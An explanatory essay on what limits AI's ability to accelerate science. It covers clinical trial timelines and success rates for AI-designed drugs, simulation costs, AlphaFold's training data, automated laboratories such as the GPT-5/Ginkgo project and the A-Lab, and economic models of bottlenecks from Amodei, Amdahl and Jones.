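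The trial of rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how the time within one trial is divided. The disease scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. AI software chose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's schedule. The article lists September 2025 for the first patient, which must be a misprint for 2026, because Insilico did not announce the trial until July 2026.

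With that correction, the plan covers 48 months. Enrolling 320 patients takes the first 26. The last patient then takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the first results follow about a month later, in December 2029. Insilico allows three months to apply for approval and six for regulators to decide. Only 12 of the 48 months are set by how long it takes to see whether the drug works in the lungs.

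More than half of the trial's time goes on finding patients. Insilico expects to use about 50 hospitals and clinics, so each needs to enrol only one patient every four months. With twice as many sites, enrolment might take 13 months. Money, better organisation and software that finds suitable patients could shorten such a trial considerably before the disease itself set the limit. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people in their vaccine trial in under four months, though healthy volunteers are much easier to find than people with a rare lung disease.

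AI has shortened the work that comes before clinical trials. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico went from finding the target to choosing a compound in roughly 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) gives its average as 12 to 18 months, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. It makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules for each drug, while conventional programmes often make thousands. This suggests that the software saves rounds of laboratory work as well as thinking time, although Insilico does not report how many rounds it needs.

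The time saved is small compared with the total development time. Zhavoronkov told reporters that once a company has its compound, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Insilico found the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost 11 years later. If discovery had taken no time, the wait would still have been more than nine years.

Estimates of the time and money needed to develop a drug depend on what they include. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites up to 15 years and $2.6 billion for all of research and development. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives an average of 10.8 years and $670.8 million for the trials, including the cost of capital and of drugs that fail.

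### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. According to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, success rates between 2014 and 2023 were 47% in Phase I, 28% in Phase II, 55% in Phase III and 92% for approval applications. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 6.7%, or about one approval for every 15 drugs that enter trials.

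*Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of 24 AI-designed drugs had passed Phase I by the end of 2023, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. In Phase II, only about 40% succeeded, and BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* notes that AI-focused companies had completed just ten trials.

These samples are too small to give precise success rates. The 95% confidence interval is about 69% to 96% for 21 successes in 24 trials, and about 17% to 69% for four in ten. The Phase I rate is therefore probably better than the historical one, but the Phase II result is consistent with either no improvement or a doubling. Sources also disagree about the baseline for Phase II. BioSpace reports an analysis by the data company PitchBook that finds an improvement on an industry average of 29%, while *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* calls 40%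 comparable to historical norms.

*Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by setting small companies' programmes that used AI against other programmes at companies of the same size. In the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase I, a much higher rate than for the others. Their Phase II success rate was about the same, and too few of them had finished Phase III to analyse. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reported a Phase II success rate of 45% for AI-focused companies, compared with 29% for the industry, also from limited data.

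This pattern makes sense because Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including its safety and how long it stays in the body, while Phase II depends on the biological question of whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* explains that most drugs that fail in trials fit a lock that was the wrong target.

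The Phase I advantage may also come partly from cautious choices of project. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-studied biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Comparing companies of the same size doesn't rule out this explanation.

It matters a lot which phase improves. The table starts from Norstella's rates and shows how many drugs must enter each phase for every approval.

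| Assumption | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry rates | 15.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Phase I success rises to 85% | 8.3 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Phase II success rises to 40% | 10.5 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Both | 5.8 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

Better molecules alone would nearly halve the number of drugs that have to start trials, but companies would still need seven Phase II programmes for each approval. Running fewer would require better knowledge of which targets matter.

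As of October 2026, the FDA had not given full approval to any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest is zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill. In two Phase III trials, 33% and 25% of patients taking it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1% on a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data on $4B psoriasis bet* (2026). In another trial, more than 35% had clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate with a rival pill, Sotyktu (BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*). The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

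Zasocitinib is strong evidence that computers can help design a better drug for a known protein, but not that they can find the right protein to target, because Sotyktu already acted on the same one. The label "AI-designed" is also doubtful. The software behind zasocitinib combines machine learning with physics simulations, and the head of Schrödinger, which supplied it, says his company wasn't calling it AI.

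Rentosertib is a harder test because AI chose the target too. In a 12-week Phase IIa trial of 71 patients, those on 60 milligrams once a day could force out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo lost 20.3. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% ranges of 10.9 to 185.9 for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. A rough calculation from these ranges puts the difference between the groups at −11 to 248 millilitres. The result is promising, but chance could still explain it, so the larger trial is necessary.

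Other AI drugs have disappointed. Verge Genomics' treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not advance past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* cites Recursion Pharmaceuticals' REC-994, which showed limited efficacy, and a drug that Exscientia abandoned when a competitor's data suggested the approach would not work well.

So far, AI has made discovery faster and probably raised success rates in Phase I trials. There is little sign that it has improved success rates in Phase II, and none that it has made trials faster across the industry. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, thinks that within a decade AI could cut average development time from 12 years to about eight, and he hopes it could also raise the share of drugs that win approval from 8% to 12%.

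Technology leaders predict much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. Demis Hassabis has suggested that AI could help solve all diseases within a decade, though Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs, had not yet tested a medicine on people in late November 2026. At the present pace, ten years is enough for only one full set of human trials. Even at Narasimhan's pace, companies could not use the final results of one drug's trials to develop and test another drug within the decade. The boldest forecasts can therefore come true only if trials become much shorter or if progress depends mainly on faster laboratory work.

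### One collider and an exploding star

Particle physicists who need the highest energies all depend on one machine, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, so they can't avoid long waits by running many projects at once. Peter Higgs and others proposed the particle now named after him in 1964. The European laboratory CERN approved the collider in 1994, produced its first collisions in 2009 and announced the discovery of the particle in 2012. The evidence came 48 years after the theory, and developing the theory sooner would only have lengthened the wait.

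Amodei accepts this limit. He has written, as Mukunda notes in The Korea Times, that particle physics has plenty of theories but too little collider data to tell which is right, and that superintelligence might not change this. A very capable AI might design a cheaper collider or find a way to test a theory with existing instruments. If neither were possible, physicists would have to wait for somebody to build a larger collider.

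Astronomers often can't produce the event they want to study, whatever their resources. In February 1987, detectors on Earth recorded about two dozen neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with anything, from a star that had exploded in a neighbouring galaxy. The burst lasted a few seconds. No one could have made it happen earlier, and a detector that was switched off that day could not record it later.

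### What becomes scarce when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, asks what would limit science if machines became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly everything a scientist does on a computer. He calls the result the scarcity inversion. Hypotheses, software and analysis become plentiful, and science has to economise on four other things:

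- Selection: deciding which questions and proposals deserve attention.
- Physical access: getting the samples, instruments and observing time to test them.
- Validation: working out which claims the evidence supports, and how firmly.
- Institutional choice: deciding whether to act on those claims, and who answers for the outcome.

Machine reasoning would still use chips and electricity, but one more hypothesis would cost far less than the experiment needed to test it.

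DeBardeleben illustrates how experiments set the pace of discovery with a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to reduce them to 40. The programme can make only six of these, and the instrument schedule has room for only two. Scientists then have to check the measurements against calibration records and the history of each sample before they can declare a success. If the agents generated a million compositions instead of 10,000, the schedule would still have room for only two.

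He raises a serious objection himself. Choosing experiments and judging evidence are both forms of reasoning, so capable machines should make them easier too. He answers that a limit remains wherever a task needs something that inference can't supply. AI can improve the analysis behind a decision, but it has no access to a measurement that nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution.

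This answer is convincing about physical access, but it leaves a lot of room for better reasoning to improve selection. Suppose each of the two materials in the example has a 5% chance of working, so that the chance of at least one working is about 10%. If better reasoning raised each material's chance to 50%, the chance of at least one working would be 75%, using the same two places on the instrument. Selection would still matter because those places are scarce, though good judgement might be plentiful.

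DeBardeleben also cites evidence that machines are still bad at selecting ideas. In one experiment, an AI system generated ideas for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, its new concepts stopped moving further from its starting point, though it kept finding connections among them. In tests, automatic methods for ranking hypotheses were far from reliable. Current systems do have these faults, but that isn't evidence about machines that outperform people at nearly all such work.

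DeBardeleben's warning about shared mistakes is harder to dismiss. Every project in a programme can look sensible even if they all rest on the same false assumption, and several AI models may agree on it because they learned from the same data. Drug companies already crowd around the same targets. The investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 programmes for each of the eight most popular, and he expects AI to make the crowding worse. DeBardeleben recommends reserving some facility time for experiments that could disprove the prevailing view.

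Validating a result takes both computing and experiments. Machines can check calculations, look for contradictions and trace a claim back to its data, all of which should become cheaper. But the decisive check on whether a drug helps patients is another trial, which requires enrolling more patients and another year of treatment.

Institutional choice differs from the other three because people can change the rules. DeBardeleben argues that current AI agents can't be accountable as people and organisations are, since their future doesn't depend on how they behave. A person or organisation must therefore accept responsibility for a risky decision, but doing so need not take long. In 2020 the FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine for emergency use 18 days after the company applied, whereas Insilico allows six months for rentosertib.

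## Simulation, stored data and robot laboratories

More computing power can replace some experiments and speed up others. A simulation calculates a result from the laws of physics, and a model trained on old measurements predicts it from similar cases. Software can choose which of the remaining experiments to try next, and robots can run them.

### Calculating matter from its laws

Schrödinger's equation, published in 1926, describes how the electrons in ordinary matter behave. In principle it could be used to calculate the strength of an alloy or how tightly a drug binds to a protein. The exact calculation is far too large, because every electron affects the others and the computer has to keep track of all their joint arrangements. For n particles that can each be in only two states, this takes 2ⁿ numbers. Fifty particles need about 10¹⁵ numbers, and a hundred about 10³⁰.

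Quantum computers could one day avoid this growth for some materials, because their own parts follow the same equation. For now, chemists rely on approximations. The most widely used, density functional theory (DFT), works with the overall density of electrons at each point instead of their joint arrangements. The compute it needs typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times the compute can handle about 2.2 times as many atoms. Coupled cluster theory is more accurate, but the compute needed for its standard form grows with about the seventh power of the number of atoms, so the same increase can handle only about 1.4 times as many. DFT would be exact if physicists knew the formula for one part of the electrons' energy. Because they don't, they use approximate formulas and compare the results with measurements to find out which ones to trust.

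Simulating how atoms move takes still more computation, because the simulation has to advance in steps of about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second) to capture the fastest vibrations. An *E. coli* bacterium contains about 10¹¹ atoms and takes around 20 minutes to divide at its fastest, which is 6 × 10¹⁷ steps. Even if the simulation replaced quantum mechanics with simple rules for the forces and needed only 1,000 operations per atom at each step, one division would take 6 × 10³¹ operations, or about two billion years on one AI chip.

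Split among 20 million chips, the arithmetic would take about a century, but the steps have to run one after another. At one microsecond per step, roughly the speed the fastest purpose-built machines reach on far smaller systems, they would take 19,000 years however many chips were available. The simulation would also need the starting position of every molecule in the cell, which nobody has measured.

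AI has made simpler calculations much faster. A network trained on DFT results can estimate the energy of a new material in a tiny fraction of the time DFT takes. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) quotes a Microsoft account of one search in which supercomputers alone could have examined about 1,000 candidates, while AI screening raised the number to 32.5 million in 80 hours. But a network trained on DFT results also reproduces their errors, so examining more candidates doesn't make each prediction more reliable.

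### Making 34 predicted materials

Three public databases each list about 100,000 compounds that calculations predict to be stable. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that the databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together in an electric arc and used X-rays to identify what formed. Only eight compounds had the predicted structure or a close variant, and chemists had already reported three of those. By the strictest count, the 34 attempts produced three new materials.

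In ten samples, different elements mixed across positions that the prediction had assigned to one element each. Eleven others split into several compounds, mostly known ones. The calculations assume a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, but heat favours disorder, and a sample that cools quickly can stay disordered. A compound also counts as stable in the databases if its energy is lower than that of every competing combination they contain, so a missing competitor can make an unstable compound look stable. Some of the energies are also wrong. Of the 31 compounds that appear in more than one database, 14 are listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

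Eleven of the 34 compounds passed three checks: a low estimated risk of disorder, lower energy than their competitors, and atoms that would return to their places after a small push. All eight successes were among those eleven. Di Gianluca and colleagues found this pattern in the same 34 results, so it still needs to be tested on other compounds.

The disorder estimate comes from a model trained on compounds that chemists had already made, so the filter depends on old experiments as well as simulation. Chemical knowledge helps too. In the most successful earlier test, 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed, all from one family that chemists understand well. Another group, working on less familiar compounds, made none of its 15. DeBardeleben argues that because measurements show where scientists can trust simulated results, they become more valuable as simulations multiply.

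### The data behind AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) recounts that researchers long depended on laborious methods such as X-ray crystallography to find these shapes, while computer predictions had only limited success. But in 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a blind contest to predict protein structures that had been measured but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements.

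The computing used to train AlphaFold 2 was a small expense compared with the laboratory work behind its training data. The model learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. The archive's American operators assume that redetermining one structure would cost about $100,000, so replacing them all would cost around $17 billion. Training took 128 processor cores about 11 days. That is less than 10²² FLOP, or under a ten-thousandth of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

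The sequences of proteins related by evolution supplied more data. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so comparing versions of the protein from thousands of species reveals which parts of the chain lie close together. Predictions are generally less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predicted protein structures with X-ray data in 2023. Many matched closely, but some were wrong even where AlphaFold's confidence scores were high. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, so a biologist can often start from a likely structure instead of spending months or years finding one. The structure alone doesn't show whether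 a drug that blocks the protein would help a patient.

### Cells, where data are thinner

In 2012 Markus Covert's group at Stanford simulated a whole bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. They combined 28 smaller models of processes such as copying DNA, rather than following individual atoms, and used more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications. Simulating one cell division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real division.

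Nobody has measured enough to build such a model of a human cell by hand, so researchers have trained neural networks on the gene activity of millions of individual cells. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested whether these networks could predict how gene activity changes when researchers activate two genes at once. They compared the networks with a rule that combines the effects of activating each gene alone. If one gene doubles the activity of a third gene and another triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold rise.

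None of the networks beat the rule, even though the rule can't predict any interaction between the two genes. Other researchers have since argued that the usual error measures understate how well the networks predict, and that some networks beat simple baselines on better measures. Newer networks may also have improved. But data is severely lacking. The experiment behind this test covered 124 pairs of genes. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and therefore about 200 million pairs, before counting different cell types, doses and times.

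### Halving the possibilities

Nobody can measure 200 million pairs in every kind of cell, so researchers' choice of experiments matters. Suppose a coating starts to crack at one of 16 temperatures, all equally likely. The uncertainty is log₂ 16, or four bits. The expected information from a test is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it.

Heating a sample to the middle of the range rules out eight of the sixteen possibilities whether or not it cracks, which gives one bit of information. Heating it only to the lowest temperature has a one-in-sixteen chance of cracking it, and gives 0.34 bits on average. Repeatedly halving the range finds the answer in four tests, while working up from the bottom takes 8.4 on average. With a million possible temperatures, halving would take 20 tests and working upwards about half a million. If tests differ in price, the team can compare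 the expected information per dollar.

With halving, the team needs each result before it can start the next test. If the team has time for only two rounds, it can test three temperatures in each, which takes six tests instead of four. With a single round, it has to run 15 tests at once.

Noise also reduces the saving. If one test in ten gives the wrong answer, each test yields at most 0.53 bits, and gaining four bits takes about eight tests. If one in four is wrong, it takes about 21. An early wrong answer also sends later tests to the wrong half of the range, so the team has to repeat measurements before relying on them.

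*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how much this kind of choice has reduced the number of experiments needed in laboratories where software selects the experiments and robots run them. In the median comparison, the software needed a sixth as many experiments as the reference method, usually random choice. Random search takes about 69 attempts to have an even chance of finding a result in the top 1%, so a sixfold reduction would bring that to about 12. The reduction tended to be larger when there were more ingredients or settings to adjust.

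Most of these comparisons replayed stored data instead of running both searches in a laboratory, and few used a human expert as the baseline. A competent chemist doesn't choose at random, so the saving over ordinary research is probably less than sixfold.

### What automated laboratories have achieved

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks prepared and measured the mixtures. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, has no robots of its own. Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested its suggestions for treating liver fibrosis. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to make solid compounds from powders.

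| Project | Experiments | Work by people | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | About 36,000 mixtures in six months | Wrote the robots' protocols, prepared materials, improved the DNA and cell extract | A recipe published in 2025 | $422 per gram of protein instead of $698 |
| Co-Scientist | Three suggested kinds of drug | Chose what to test and did the laboratory work | Two drugs that Peltz chose | Two of three worked in cultured tissue, none of Peltz's two |
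| A-Lab | 57 target compounds in 17 days | Rechecked the X-ray results by hand | None | 36 compounds made, four uncertain |

Ginkgo's 40% saving is useful, but it's hard to say how much of it GPT-5 produced. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and the project's standard set-up used less of both in nearly every mixture. By the published figures, a litre of the cheapest new mixture costs about $1,280 instead of $1,676, and roughly four-fifths of that difference comes from using less extract and DNA. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that worked well with the smaller amounts, and the best one yielded 27% more protein than the published recipe.

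Other changes contributed to that yield. After the third round, staff switched to a different DNA design and improved the extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. Results then improved sharply. The project did not compare GPT-5's mixtures with mixtures chosen at random or by a conventional algorithm and run on the same robots.

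A mixture usually reacts for 20 hours, so six rounds needed only five days of the six months for reactions, if all the mixtures in a round reacted together. Most of the remaining time went on preparing materials, running thousands of mixtures through a limited number of machines and fixing problems. Identical mixtures on some early plates gave results that varied by more than 40%, until staff reformulated several ingredients and cut the typical variation to 17%. The robots made each mixture four times to average out this variation.

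In the first three rounds, another AI model graded GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. Its grades didn't clearly predict which mixtures would work, and progress continued in two later rounds when the team chose among the valid designs at random. Smith and colleagues tried to make 12 other proteins with one of the new mixtures and could detect nine. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it showed the cost saving for only one protein and that the work still needed experienced people.

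The comparison between Co-Scientist and an expert is much smaller. If two of the five drugs worked and the AI had no advantage, both would still be among its three suggestions 30% of the time. As *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) explains, Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses by having AI judges compare them. It doesn't calculate how probable each mechanism is or design experiments to tell them apart.

Co-Scientist also proposed how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, matching an unpublished finding from Imperial College London. The novelty of this result was disputed because the Imperial group had published part of the mechanism in 2023 and the system had access to that paper. Combining the published pieces was still useful, but it was a smaller step than working out the mechanism from scratch.

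A similar system, Robin, came closer to completing the loop because it also analysed the results and proposed follow-up experiments. *Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) reports that the system identified ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as a candidate for treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People did the laboratory work, and studies of ten diseases took about ten weeks, according to *FlowSearch* (2025). The support for ripasudil came from cells, which is weak evidence that the drug would preserve anyone's sight.

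### The dispute over the A-Lab

In November 2023, the A-Lab team first reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. About two-thirds were more likely to be known compounds in which elements mixed at random, as in many of the samples that Di Gianluca and colleagues made. Chemists had already reported most of the others.

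In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirmed 36 of the compounds after rechecking the data by hand and classed four as inconclusive. They removed one more because it had been included in the training data by mistake. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The corrected total still includes partly disordered versions of a target, which Di Gianluca and colleagues would not count as successes.

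*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reasonably argues that the A-Lab showed a machine could propose, make and analyse compounds over a short campaign, but that claims of discovery need separate checks. The lab made the compounds in 17 days, but settling how many it had made took more than two years. Better analysis software could shorten the checking, since much of the argument was about how to interpret existing data.

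Robots have become more reliable at physical work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the Rainbow system made 3,648 batches of light-emitting crystals while searching for the best recipe for each of six colours. In a test of a laboratory described in *Qumus* (2026), someone removed a silicon chip partway through an experiment without telling the AI. The AI detected the missing chip through its camera and prepared another. It then mislabelled the new material as graphene, detected the failure, started again and succeeded.

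These laboratories handle small samples and standard procedures. DeBardeleben expects such systems to help much less in fields that depend on large facilities, fieldwork or events that happen only once.

### Can AI work out what is going on?

Choosing experiments to halve a list of hypotheses works only if the correct hypothesis is on the list. If humidity causes the coating to crack, no choice of temperatures will reveal it, so someone has to think of testing humidity.

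Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, tested language models on this kind of scientific work with 1,125 questions from 43 research situations and with eight longer projects. They concluded that larger models and longer reasoning brought diminishing returns. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high changed its accuracy from 70% to 69% in biology, 74% to 75% in materials science and 58% to 60% in physics. The leading models also tended to make the same mistakes, so having them vote would help little.

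The plateau had exceptions even then. Chemistry scores rose from 53% to 60% with the same increase in effort. On the 86 hardest questions, GPT-5 Pro answered nine that every other model got wrong, although it cost 12 times as much. The models also did well on some projects despite weak scores on the related questions. In one project, three models had to find which of 1.37 million metal compounds was best for one property. Each found it within 100 suggestions, with a computer supplying the result after each round.

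*Large Discovery Models* (2026) plausibly attributes slower progress in science to a lack of easy checks for most scientific questions. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning rely on such checks. Invented worlds simulated on a computer provide them, and models have quickly become better at working out the laws of these worlds. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tested models on 22 worlds with unfamiliar forces between particles. GPT-5.4 succeeded on the first attempt 0.9% of the time, while its successor, GPT-5.5, succeeded 21.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 26.4% of the time.

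*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) sets a broader test in which the model must decide what quantities exist. One of its 80 invented systems is an ecosystem with two visible populations that compete through hidden resources. The model has a budget for experiments, such as adding animals or holding one population fixed, and writes equations to explain the results. It solves a system if its equations predict the results of experiments it has not seen, including much longer runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models each solved between 17 and 24.

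A computer fitted the numbers in every model's equations, so Ji and colleagues could separate failures caused by bad equations from those caused by bad data. In 55% of the failures, the AI had collected enough data, since the true equations passed the test when fitted to the same experiments. Better data rarely made the wrong equations pass. On systems that GPT-6 Astra had solved, other models' failed equations passed in only 11 of 197 cases when refitted to data from Astra's experiments. The models also tended to choose revisions that fitted the existing data more closely over ones that predicted better.

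More capable models could therefore have solved most of the failed systems without another experiment. In the other 45% of failures, the budget allowed enough experiments to get the necessary data, so choosing experiments better could have helped. Ji and colleagues kept only systems that could be settled within the experiment budget, a guarantee that real research lacks. Every experiment also returned its result at once.

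Models also did better when they started with correct equations for a related system, solving 15 of 42 new systems, compared with 5 of 64 for models without such equations. Since a program can generate unlimited practice systems, developers could train this skill with compute alone, but checking a model's guesses about a real cell would still take experiments.

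## What happens when reasoning is plentiful and other inputs are not

Even if AI did all the reasoning in a research project for almost nothing, people would still have to grow cells, build equipment and recruit patients. The speedup would depend on how much of the work AI took over and how far extra reasoning could make up for a shortage of other inputs. Economists have long studied such problems, and two models from 2025 apply their methods to AI.

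### Amodei's five limits

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way. He gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots achieves little.

Amodei lists five things that could limit progress when intelligence is plentiful:

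- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Missing data, as in particle physics.
- Intrinsic complexity. Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- Human constraints, such as the law on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked.
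- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects these limits to hold progress back at first, but thinks intelligence will eventually make it possible to get around most of them, for example by developing cell tests to replace animal tests. He guesses that AI could speed up the most important discoveries in biology at least tenfold. Biology produces about one such discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and together these drive perhaps half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came late, such as the use of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, to edit genes. Biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

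The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In the 1980s biologists had seen only repeated stretches of DNA, and it took laboratory experiments published in 2007 to show that these protect bacteria from viruses. Better reasoning might have prompted those experiments sooner but could not have replaced them.

Amodei also thinks that AI will keep getting smarter after this point, but that other factors will limit how much difference the added intelligence makes. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid these bottlenecks. That is true, but a workaround helps only once someone has found it and built whatever it needs.

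### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what faster processing can achieve. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose AI can speed up a third of a job. Doing that part ten times faster makes the whole job 1.43 times faster, and doing it instantly makes the whole job only 1.5 times faster. Increasing the share of the job that AI can speed up helps much more. If that share is 90%, the whole job can go at most 10 times faster, and if it is 99%, at most 100 times faster.

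Speeding up one part of a process tends to move the bottleneck to another part. According to The Korea Times, researchers at Anthropic expect this to remain true even if AI can improve itself.

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work in each part of a job stays fixed, but research is more flexible. A laboratory that saves money on analysis can hire more technicians, and better analysis may reduce the number of experiments it needs.

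### How well one input can replace another

To allow for this flexibility, economists often use a formula called the constant-elasticity production function. For two inputs, P and I, output is

Y = [a P^θ + (1 − a) I^θ]^(1/θ),

where a is the weight on the first input and θ describes how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − θ), measures how strongly buyers respond to prices. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% fall in the relative price of one input leads them to use about 0.5% more of it relative to the other.

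When θ is 1, output is an ordinary weighted average of the two inputs, and enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. When θ is −1, output is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller input. Amdahl's law is based on the same kind of average. As θ falls towards minus infinity, output depends only on the scarcer input.

In the table, both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, so output also starts at 1. Only I then increases.

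| θ | Elasticity | Output at I = 10 | Output at I = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 5.5 | 500.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |
| 0 (limiting case) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.67 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Minus infinity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Output has a ceiling whenever θ is below zero, but if θ is only slightly below zero, the ceiling is too high to matter much. When θ is −0.1, for example, even a thousandfold increase in I leaves output at less than 2% of the ceiling. An argument that intelligence and physical inputs are complementary is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how complementary they are.

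### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this formula to research. He treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, which include microscopes and particle colliders as well as computers. The rate of progress depends on the output of all the tasks together, with θ below zero. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

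In this model, a small improvement in machines speeds up progress by the size of the improvement times the machines' share of research spending. Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. If all of the remaining third counts as machines, making them 1% better speeds up progress by about a third of 1%. Each further improvement adds less, because machines take up less of the budget as they get better.

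Now suppose that machines become infinitely good at their tasks and θ is −1. Those tasks no longer slow the rest, so progress is 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory can also move the third of its budget it spent on machines to the remaining work, which gives another factor of 1.5. Together, the two changes make progress 2.25 times as fast. Machines that are 100 times better give a factor of 2.04.

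AI can't do the work of a microscope or a building, so Jones also considers a case in which AI does only half of the machine tasks. Five-sixths of the old spending then goes to tasks that AI doesn't improve, and the limit falls to 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44.

The limits are much higher if AI also takes over tasks from people. If q is the share of today's spending that goes to tasks AI can't improve, the limit is (1/q)^(1 − 1/θ). The table gives Jones's results for θ = −1. The results for the two other values of θ and for the extra case in the last row are calculated from his formula.

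| Tasks at which AI or other machines become infinitely good | Share of spending on other tasks | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.3 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 58 | 225 | 3,375 |
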